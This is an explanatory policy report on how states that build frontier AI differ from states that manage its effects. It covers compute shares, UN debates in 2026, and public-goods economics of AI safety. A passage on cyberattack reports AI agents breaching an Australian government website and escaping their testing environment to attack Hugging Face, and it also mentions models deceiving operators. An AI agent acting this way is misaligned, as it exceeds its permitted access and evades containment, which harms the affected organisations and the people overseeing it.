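# Bridging the gap between states that build frontier AI and states that mainly manage its effects

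## What separates the states that build frontier AI from the states that live with it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can hold conversations, write software, reason about science and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. This year's leading model will trail next year's, so a country stays at the frontier only as long as its developers keep training new ones. That takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the leading models. In some 190 other states, citizens and firms use these systems, and governments have to manage the effects on jobs, crime and public services, mostly without being able to look inside the models.

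AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because somebody misuses a model, it fails at a task people trusted it with, or its operators lose control of it. It involves testing models before release, building safeguards into them, monitoring how they behave in use and reporting what goes wrong. Much of this work requires access to the model itself, and the developer decides who gets that access.

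In March 2025 Blomquist, Siegel, Harack and colleagues suggested that governments treat AI safety as a global public good and divide the work between levels of government. In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practicably shut others out. A street lamp, for example, gets no dimmer as more people walk past, and it lights the pavement for all of them, including those who pay no local taxes. These properties encourage free riding, where people enjoy the good and leave others to pay for it. A public good is global when its benefits reach people everywhere. The eradication of smallpox is a standard example, since it protects even countries that contributed nothing to the campaign.

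### Compute, models and chips

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from every region, estimates that 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. All other countries share the remaining 10%.

The label "top 500" overstates how complete the underlying data are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) bases the shares, which describe March 2025, on about 500 large AI systems found in company announcements and other public records. It estimates that these systems hold only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The paper warns that one additional machine could noticeably change the distribution, but describes the country totals as broadly representative after a cross-check against other data. The data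 on China are the least reliable. China's share in the dataset rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real trend or a result of patchy records. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using data from the research group Epoch AI, also advise reading Chinese compute figures as lower bounds.

A newer estimate based on customs records gives much the same result. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of studies, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz calculate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The two estimates are not fully independent, because three of the supercomputer study's four authors had Epoch AI affiliations, but they use different methods and find nearly the same American share. The Chinese share is still hard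 to estimate. Juniewicz estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (the unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). Her median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

A machine's location also doesn't show who owns it or who uses it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of world AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their chips are abroad, so a government can have a large data centre on its territory and still have little say over what runs there. A firm in Nairobi, meanwhile, can rent a machine in Virginia through the cloud. For a non-frontier state, figures for the compute it hosts therefore probably overstate its control and understate its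 access.

Catching up costs so much that few countries try. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and drew as much power as 250,000 American households. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems had roughly doubled every year since 2019. If that continues, the hardware for the leading system in 2030 will cost about $200 billion.

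The United Nations Panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. It credits Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but that report gives lower numbers: 50 for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The most likely reason is timing, because Stanford HAI used a February 2026 snapshot of a database to which Epoch AI keeps adding models. In both counts, the United States and China account for more than four in five notable models. "Notable" is a looser test than "frontier", because Epoch AI admits models for historical significance or high citation rates as well as for state-of-the-art performance. A country with one notable model may therefore well have none at the frontier.

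China is a frontier state more because of the quality of its models than because of its compute. As of March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, even though Chinese developers have a far weaker supply of hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if US export controls block access to foreign memory chips. China's position at the frontier is therefore less secure than that of the United States.

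Chip supply is even more concentrated, and partly in different countries. The United Nations Panel identifies three steps at which a single supplier has 80% or more of the world market. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips; and Nvidia in the United States designs them. Nvidia's share appears somewhat smaller when measured by installed capacity instead of sales. Stanford HAI puts its chips at just over 60% of world AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The three largest firms together hold more than 60% of each of the markets for high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and paid access to AI models. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan trains a leading model, but American developers depend on both for their chips.

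### Access and influence

Use of AI has spread much further than the ability to build it. The Panel describes adoption in the global South as lagging far behind the North. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) reports adoption at 27.5% of working-age people in the North and 15.4% in the South, with the gap widening. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* explains that these figures include anyone aged 15 to 64 who has used a generative AI product, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who works with one all day.

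Heavy use of AI evidently does not require a domestic AI industry. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with 70.1% of working-age people using an AI product, and Norway, Ireland and France are all near 48%. The United States, which builds more leading models than any other country, ranks 21st with 31.3%. At the low end, iAfrica reports from the same data that 23.1% of working-age South Africans used such a product in early 2026, compared with 10.1% of Nigerians and 8.7% of Kenyans.

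The United Nations Panel's central claim is that the divide is partly about access to AI but more about the capacity to influence how AI develops. The Panel divides that capacity into infrastructure, above all compute within a country's borders; talent, or the ability to train, attract and keep specialists; and governance, or a public service able to understand, guide and regulate the technology. These depend on one another. A country without its own infrastructure or testing capacity tends to lose its specialists, and without them it has little to contribute when others write the technical standards.

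Safeguards designed in one place may not fit conditions in another. Models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and the Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in a local language. To get a poorly fitting safeguard corrected, a government must be able to demonstrate the failure, which takes testers and test data in the right language. It must also have some leverage over the developer, through its market, its laws or something else the developer needs. Giving every citizen an AI subscription would provide neither. Private firms, which produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and when to release a model.

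Access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, does give a government some control. It can keep sensitive data at home, adapt the model to local languages and use it without the risk that a foreign company will cut off access. But the user also becomes responsible for safety, because the producer can no longer monitor the model or step in when someone misuses it, and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards by further training. Managing these risks well takes compute and specialists, which such countries are short of. Downloading a model also gives them no say in how the next one is trained.

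The Panel supports this point more with argument than with measurement. It offers no index of influence, and it concedes that capacity is "currently undermeasured" because the standard frameworks cover investments, training programmes and institutions but leave out the surrounding ecosystem and deliberate efforts to build human skills. The best evidence for the claim is that wealthy countries fall short as well. According to the Panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules to them. Experts who do work in government mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Norway is well placed on access to AI but much less so on influence.

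Participation in international talks is the only part of influence for which the Panel gives a count. Citing the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, it states that 118 countries, predominantly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The count dates from 2025 and is now partly out of date. In July 2026 the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an event covered in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But an invitation to Geneva gives a state only modest influence, because a delegation with no one who can evaluate a model has to rely on what others say the model can do.

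### Four countries on one scale

"Frontier" and "non-frontier" are convenient labels for states that differ by degree. The table compares four countries' capacities to train frontier models, host compute, test models and enforce rules.

| Country | Training frontier models | Hosting compute | Testing models | Enforcing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading | About three-quarters of known capacity | High, though dependent on developers' cooperation | High in principle: the main developers are under its jurisdiction |
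| United Kingdom | Strong research, no leading model of its own | Marginal | High for a non-frontier state | Moderate: capable regulators, developers mostly abroad |
| India | Domestic models behind the frontier | Small | Early | Moderate: a very large market, young laws |
| Kenya | None | Very small | Minimal | Low against foreign developers, despite a data protection law |

The entries for training and compute rest on the counts above. Those for testing and enforcement are judgements, since comparable measurements hardly exist.

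The United Kingdom has almost none of the compute but is near the top in testing. Pilz and colleagues describe its role in compute, like that of Germany and Japan, as marginal. London is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, but an American company owns it, and Stanford HAI counts its models as Google's when it ranks organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with contributors from many countries. Testing a model costs a small fraction of what training one does, so a mid-sized state can afford to be good at it.

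States also differ in the money available for training. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts British public commitments to AI at $1.6 billion from 2013 to 2024, the highest in Europe. Private investors in the United States spent $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

India and Kenya both fall within the 10% of compute left to the rest of the world, but they have little else in common. The United Nations Panel lists India among the countries whose developers contribute open-weight models. India also passed a data protection law in 2023 and announced its own AI safety institute in early 2025, and no large AI company would lightly give up a market of its size. Kenya has had a data protection act and a commissioner to enforce it since 2019, and it was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. But it lacks the staff and compute to test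 a frontier model, and its market is too small for a developer in California to change a product to keep it.

A state's ability to enforce AI rules depends more on its market size and legal reach than on its technical strength. The European Union hosts little compute and trains few leading models, yet providers of high-risk AI systems on its market will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. Few countries acting alone could expect an American developer to comply with such a duty.

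The bridge powers, which fall between the United States and Kenya, are mid-sized economies that train no leading model alone but could do so by pooling resources. The United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, Canada and South Korea are the obvious candidates. South Korea has gone furthest by itself, with five notable models in 2025, four of them from LG AI Research. India could join them on size and talent, though it has further to go on compute and testing. The Panel lends the idea some support, writing that developing AI may now take coalitions that share data, capital, compute, energy and talent. But pooling existing machines would not be enough. In March 2025, all the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues had found in the European Union added up to 50,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Colossus alone contained. The true European total is certainly higher, since the dataset misses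 most of the world's capacity, but a coalition would still have to build new machines, and keep building them as the cost of the leading system rises.

These differences don't match the familiar split between global North and South well. China considers itself part of the South but is one of the two frontier states. The United Arab Emirates, which United Nations statistics usually group with the developing economies, leads the world in AI use and has produced an open-weight model family, Falcon. Norway and Ireland are in the North but train no leading models. A policy that offered testing capacity only to the South would miss many northern governments that lack it, while one that held the North responsible for frontier models would include dozens of states that have never trained one and leave out China. The terms are still useful for describing who uses AI and whose languages it handles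 well, but control of the technology separates the two states that build it from all the others, among which the bridge powers are closest to building it themselves.

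## What do countries without frontier AI have to manage, and what do they ask for?

Governments that have little control over frontier AI still have to deal with its effects in their hospitals, schools, ministries and labour markets. Researchers have documented some of these effects, while others are forecasts that depend on assumptions about how fast AI improves and how widely people adopt it. The best-documented harms are errors in languages that developers rarely test and sexual deepfakes of children. Evidence on fraud is limited, and there is almost none on harm to jobs in poor countries. Forecasts of economic growth from AI vary enormously. With evidence this uneven, governments at the United Nations in September 2026 asked for quite different things.

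### Failures in little-tested languages and settings

Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the United Nations Panel, machine translation in this language has rendered smallpox as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. The Panel warns that such mistakes can be life-threatening, but it gives no error rate and no case of a patient who came to harm.

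People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise their models for a small fraction of them. Even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages have the social, economic and digital foundations needed for useful AI, yet remain unserved. It cites recent studies in which the gap between dominant and neglected languages has not narrowed. Safeguards are also weaker in neglected languages.

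Adapting a system to local conditions often helps. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's main report on AI this year, told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages and dialects now outperform some other models in those languages. In one comparison the Panel cites, the assistant in a national health app diagnosed patients with 93% accuracy at first assessment, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight because an existing care network provided follow-up treatment. A district with no eye specialist would have gained much less from the same software.

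The Panel's clearest experimental evidence from a non-frontier state comes from a 2025 randomised trial of nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than pupils without AI, and those who used a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. When the researchers later tested what the pupils had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, which a ministry looking only at practice scores would have missed. The hint-based tutor reduced this loss.

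In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that international safety work concentrates on "model risks" and neglects "deployment risks". Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its operators or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when institutions use a system on people who cannot contest the result. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans and automated welfare decisions that cannot be appealed. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms, because the tests don't examine how institutions use it.

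Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, illustrates the problem but does not count the people who lost loans or benefits. Some failures fit both of her categories. A model mistranslates Tigrinya because it was trained on too little of the language, and the error reaches a patient because a clinic uses the output without checking it. The developer could have tested the model in Tigrinya or disabled the language, and the clinic could have kept a human translator.

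### Deepfakes, fraud and cyberattack

The Panel's largest figure for actual victims in non-frontier states is an estimated 1.2 million children, in 11 countries of the global South, whose images have been manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. The 11 countries have fewer than a billion people in total, which rules out China and India. The Panel describes the numbers as increasing alarmingly. Offenders can make these images by adapting openly available models, so tighter control of the newest frontier systems would do little to protect these children.

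Researchers also counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Their effect on voters is much harder to establish. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference, the first such decision in European history. But the legal dispute continues, partly over the role of a platform's algorithm.

The evidence on AI-assisted fraud consists mostly of warnings. In September 2026 Pakistan's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates, Shafqat Ali Khan, told a United Nations crime congress in Abu Dhabi that the misuse of AI was adding to the risks of cross-border crime. He asked for technical assistance, training and technology transfer so that developing countries could keep up. Gulf News' *Pakistan urges global action as AI reshapes crime threats* contains no figure for losses, and the Panel doesn't estimate what AI-assisted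 fraud costs any country. Without such figures, it is hard to tell how much help a country needs or whether the help is working.

Researchers have measured AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks much better than the resulting damage. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known flaw in real software. The Panel reports that frontier models previewed in 2026 succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Defenders can use the same skill. With help from advanced models, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The companies behind the strongest of these models gave access only to selected organisations.

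This arrangement only partly helps countries outside the group. A repaired Firefox protects a ministry in Lusaka as well as one in London, if they install the update. Software written for a single country's tax office or power company does not benefit unless its defenders can use a capable model themselves. The Panel considers the global South disproportionately exposed because it relies on foreign software and has limited capacity to contain and repair damage. The Panel reasonably infers this from weak defences, but does not compare actual losses in rich and poor countries.

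Wealthy states without frontier AI are vulnerable too. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files (The Business Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Australia has far more cyber expertise than most countries, but it doesn't decide how an American company tests its agents.

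On the day Albanese spoke, the Security Council was discussing AI with the heads of several developers. Clément Delangue, co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, described an attack on his company by OpenAI agents that had escaped their testing environment. He said Hugging Face used a Chinese model in its defence because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Safeguards that stop criminals from using a model to attack can also hinder defenders, and a small foreign agency may find it harder than a well-connected technology company to get an exception.

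### Jobs and growth

In *Unlocking the Potential* (2026), Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate how much AI could add to the economies of sub-Saharan Africa, combining each country's estimated exposure to AI with different scenarios for how quickly people adopt it. AI could enlarge the region's economy by about 4% over the next decade if electricity supply, internet access and digital skills improve, Colleen Goko of Reuters reports. At current levels of preparedness the gain would be just 0.2%, which IMF economists call "little more than a rounding error" in Inter Press Service's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026).

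Spread over ten years, 4% is roughly 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Nearly all of it depends on improvements the region has needed for decades. Almost a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. These improvements will be hard to pay for. In June 2026, World Bank economists warned that the poorest countries were entering the AI period with heavy debts, weak investment and little capacity to build infrastructure and skills, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

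Two months later, the World Bank was much more hopeful in its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which covers AI in developing countries generally. The report's main figures appear in a press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It expects AI to make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7% in rich ones.

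The Panel notes that in Latin America, exposure to generative AI is concentrated among urban, educated workers with formal jobs. The low share of jobs at risk nationally may therefore include much of the office work that graduates hope to find. That share could also rise as AI systems take on longer tasks, because the estimate depends on what AI can do at the time.

The Bank's headline claim is that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. If this referred to national income, it would far exceed the IMF's estimate. An economy growing by only 1% a year becomes 2.7 times as large in a century, whereas in the IMF's good scenario Africa's economy is 4% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The claim is more plausible for particular services. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, mentions medical care, education, courts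 and advice to farmers, where small, low-cost tools could partly make up for a lack of specialists whom a country would need decades to train. The Bank says even these gains depend above all on electricity, connectivity, skills and competent institutions.

Almost all measurements of AI's effect on employment come from rich countries, and they conflict. The Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data show effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. Denmark is a non-frontier state, so a country can evidently adopt foreign AI without early job losses, but Denmark has strong labour-market institutions, so its results are a poor guide to the effects in Nigeria or Bangladesh. The Panel cautions that studies of advanced economies, large firms and formal work may not apply where two-thirds of the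 world's workers live.

A country could also gain from AI and still fall further behind. The Panel describes 5–7% extra output over ten years as an intermediate forecast; the upper end is a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate for the whole world. If that forecast and the IMF's 4% both proved right, AI would speed up Africa's growth, but Africa's share of the world economy would shrink. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why Schindler and colleagues worry more about slow adoption in the region than about disruption by the technology.

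A growth forecast isn't enough to decide how much risk a government should accept, because the gains and the harms go to different people. Better weather forecasts for farmers don't help a patient who got the wrong instructions from a clinic. The IMF's estimate is a good reason to spend money on power lines and training, but a much weaker reason to put untested medical software into clinics.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

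At the end of the General Assembly's annual debate, Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Governments made four kinds of demand in their speeches: protection (rules or safeguards against harm from AI built elsewhere), access (technology, training and money), voice (a part in writing the rules) and freedom from constraint (rules that leave a country or its companies alone).

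*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects passages from the General Assembly and Security Council. The table sorts ten of them by kind of demand. Several governments made more than one kind, and the classification is a matter of judgement.

| Government | Demand or proposal | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A United Nations convention on AI | Protection |
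| Pakistan | Pacing of frontier AI that does not close off access | Protection, access |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Access |
| South Korea | A Global AI Hub, so that no country misses the basic benefits | Access |
| DR Congo | A fund to build capacity, and a part in setting standards | Access, voice |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more mineral processing at home | Voice, access |
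| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | Voice |
| Nigeria | Partners for its technology sector, and no retreat into "paranoia" | Access, freedom |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models | Freedom |
| Argentina | No pre-emptive regulation, and limited liability for companies that operate AI agents | Freedom |

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every state should be able to shape the rules for AI because AI will affect every state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected in the Security Council to developing countries being "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. The country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, connected AI infrastructure with cobalt and other critical minerals. South Africa's Ronald Lamola made a similar connection and called for more of the processing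 to be done in Africa. Both countries want a place in the AI supply chain as well as the use of finished products.

Nigerian Vice President Kashim Shettima's speech, as published in Naija News' *Full Speech* (2026), is milder than Jahangir and Hendrix's account of Nigeria pushing back against a risk-first approach. Shettima did refuse to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia", but the passage on AI neither opposes regulation nor asks for it. He compared AI to a knife, which can take a life in an attacker's hands and save one in a surgeon's, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust among nations. Later in the speech, he listed cyberattacks among the dangers that exploit gaps between national responses, and called for closer cooperation against them.

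Shettima also wanted the shift to clean energy to reflect countries' historical responsibility and capacity. He did not similarly demand that the states building frontier AI carry more of the burden of making it safe. On AI, he presented Nigeria as investing in its own technology and looking for partners.

India and Argentina both asked for freedom from constraint, but of different kinds. The Indian foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop models and strategies that suit its own goals, which leaves India free to regulate AI strictly at home. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the global South, which would make India a supplier as well as a user. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to government control of innovation as such, arguing that it gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. His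 words come from a machine transcript, so their exact wording is less certain than that of the published speeches.

### Where the demands conflict

Pakistan's position contains the sharpest conflict. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If governments agreed to ban training any model stronger than today's best, the leading companies would keep what they had, and a newcomer in Karachi could never overtake them. If developers kept training stronger models and only restricted their release, the gap between the companies that can use those models and everyone else would grow. A pause that also stopped the leading companies from using stronger models internally would be fairer, but other countries could not easily check it.

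Pakistan returned to the subject at another Security Council debate in November. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, insisted that measures taken in the name of technological security must not block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to a Turkish news report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. In the same speech he argued that AI systems must never target nuclear command and control, and that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) also reports. Pakistan is itself a nuclear power. Its requests for access and for restrictions are compatible if the restrictions apply to particular dangerous uses, but they conflict if the restrictions apply to whole models or to the chips that run them.

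Demands for protection also conflict with demands for freedom from constraint, because AI systems act across borders. If Argentina limited the liability of companies running AI agents and one of those agents damaged a hospital network in Belize, the victims might recover very little. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned in the same debate that poorly governed AI could expose critical systems and displace workers. Milei's policy might attract investment to Argentina while exposing people who have no vote there to some of its risks. The 22 leaders who backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for testing before release would presumably want companies running AI agents to face stricter duties.

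Governments that accept the need for protection still have to decide which rules would work. The World Bank advises them to begin with voluntary industry standards, anchored in international cooperation, and to apply existing laws where these standards fall short. Orembo argues that voluntary commitments can be useful where courts, data protection authorities and the press hold companies to account for what they disclose, but may do nothing in countries without such institutions. Her objection is strongest for the poorest countries the Bank advises, since existing laws help only if somebody enforces them. Faster access to AI without stronger institutions would probably increase the deployment risks that worry her.

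Giving governments more say would not resolve these disagreements, because those asking for it want to use it for different purposes. A convention open to every state, as Türkiye proposes, would have to win over governments that want strict safeguards, others that fear losing access and others that reject regulation in advance. It might satisfy Barbados about the process but offer weaker protection than an agreement among fewer states. Negotiations would also take time, and developers would keep releasing new models in the meantime.

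The capacity to test AI systems locally is easier to reconcile with all four demands. A team that could test medical translation in Tigrinya would protect patients and help hospitals adopt the tools that work, without preventing any company or country from building a model. It could also strengthen a government's voice. Orembo reports that at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks. A country with its own test results can contest that evidence.

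## In what sense is AI safety a global public good?

The result of AI safety work is the part that is most clearly a global public good. If nobody loses control of a dangerous AI system, people in every country benefit, even those whose governments did nothing to help. But many of the things that produce this result are other kinds of goods. Laboratories compete for the same chips and specialists, and a developer can keep its strongest model to itself. Economists have a theory that distinguishes these kinds of goods and helps predict which ones states will pay for and when a rich state has reason to fund work in a poor one.

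### Why states pay too little

The American economist Paul Samuelson published the modern theory of public goods in 1954 in two and a half pages, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (Pickhardt, 2009). Samuelson later traced its ideas to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years.

When people buy bread, each of them compares the price of a loaf with what that loaf is worth to them. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each user. Under the Samuelson condition, the best amount to produce is the one at which

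MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first state, or what one more unit is worth to it, and MC is the marginal cost, or what that unit costs to produce. Producing more is worthwhile as long as the sum on the left is larger than MC.

Suppose that three states each value a unit of safety at 0.4 and that the unit costs 1. Its total value is 1.2, so it is worth producing. But a state that paid for it alone would spend 1 to get 0.4, so none does.

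The three could still agree to split the cost. Each would pay about 0.33 and come out slightly ahead. If one dropped out, the other two would each have to pay 0.5 for something worth 0.4 to them, and the deal would collapse. Now suppose there are 30 states and each values the unit at 0.04. The total value is still 1.2, but four states could drop out and the remaining 26 would still gain by paying. Every state would like to be one of the four, but if more than five dropped out, the rest would lose by paying and nobody would get the unit.

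Mancur Olson, who developed this argument in the 1960s, concluded that the incentive to act together shrinks as a group grows. Large groups usually need what Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Labour unions, for example, have often made membership a condition of employment. Similarly, a government could restrict its market to AI systems whose developers meet a safety standard.

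Groups behave differently when their members value safety unequally. If one of the three states values the unit of safety at 1.1 while the others still value it at 0.4, that state gains 0.1 even after paying the whole cost of 1. Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged" group. The other two states benefit without paying, which he described as the "exploitation of the great by the small".

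Even a privileged group will probably get too little safety. A second unit is usually worth less than the first, say 0.7 to the large state and 0.3 to each of the small ones. Together they value it at 1.3, which is more than its cost of 1, so under the Samuelson condition it should be produced. But the large state won't pay 1 for something worth 0.7 to it, and the small states will pay even less.

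Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the great powers might act as a privileged group on AI safety. A large state could set strict standards to protect its own citizens, and people elsewhere would benefit too. But the paper warns that powers acting separately may drive each other into a race. In the example, if careful testing delayed the large state's best models and losing ground to a rival cost it another 0.2, the unit would cost 1.2 in total and the state would no longer pay for it alone.

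Companies face a similar problem because a developer bears the full cost of a safety measure but can't charge everyone who benefits from it. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect markets to provide too little safety. This explains why developers do less than people worldwide would want, but not how much less.

### Sum, best shot and weakest link

The examples so far assume that one state's effort simply adds to another's. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this rule with two others. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for the same discovery and one success is enough for everyone. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest effort counts. Hirshleifer's example, which *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* repeats, is an island where each inhabitant builds a section of dyke and the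 sea comes in at the lowest section.

The table applies the three rules to states that make efforts of 8, 3 and 1. X is the total supply of the good.

| Rule | Formula | Supply | Supply if the weakest state adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 12 | 13 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | 8 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 1 | 2 |

One extra unit from the weakest state raises the supply slightly under the sum rule, leaves it unchanged under best shot, and doubles it under weakest link. A rich state's reasons to pay for that unit therefore depend heavily on which rule applies.

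Suppose each unit of effort costs 1 everywhere, and the state contributing 8 units values each unit of supply at 1.1. Under the sum rule, it gains 0.1 from each unit it funds at home or abroad, so it has a reason to prefer working abroad only if the work is cheaper there. Under best shot, it could raise the supply by one by funding one more unit at home, whereas achieving the same through the weakest state would take eight units, to bring that state from 1 to 9.

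In the weakest-link case, the rich state gains by funding the weakest one. Each of the first two units costs 1 and brings a benefit of 1.1. The weakest state is then at 3, level with the middle one, so each further unit of supply requires raising both and costs 2. A rich state that values each unit at 1.1 stops there. If it valued each unit at 2.5, it would continue until all three states reached 8, spending 12 in total.

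These calculations assume that the aid adds to what the poorer state was already doing. If the poorer state cuts its own safety budget in response, the rich state pays more for the same protection.

Hirshleifer found that, compared with the sum rule, undersupply tends to be much milder under weakest link and worse under best shot. A state that neglects its section of the dyke floods itself, but it can stay out of a research race and hope that somebody else will win it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments in which participants chose in turn. The results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. The participants were individuals, though, and governments have to answer to voters and worry about rivals.

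Less free riding doesn't guarantee much protection. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) showed that when the weakest link sets everyone's protection, two parties will match each other only up to the level preferred by whichever wants less. If a poor state can manage only an effort of 1, everyone gets a protection level of 1, even if nobody is shirking. That state needs money or trained staff, and appeals to its sense of duty will achieve little.

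Most real problems fall between these rules. For cases between sum and weakest link, Hirshleifer ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave the smaller ones more weight. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, efforts of 1, 3 and 8 produce a supply of 4.1. An extra unit of effort from the weakest state adds 1 to the supply, compared with 0.2 from the strongest. Slides on global public goods from UN DESA (2023), the United Nations' economic and social affairs department, call such cases "weaker link". They also list threshold goods, which appear only once contributions reach a minimum.

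Blomquist and colleagues find all three main rules in AI safety. They treat a breakthrough in making models robust as a best-shot good, because everyone could use it once someone had found it. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety and monitoring, which every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI would need. Their example of the sum rule is joint work on safety assessment standards, which they compare to regulating chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

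The example for the sum rule is the least convincing. Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation in these standards partly because developers might otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. If one lax country can undo the work of all the others, the problem fits the weakest-link rule better than the sum rule.

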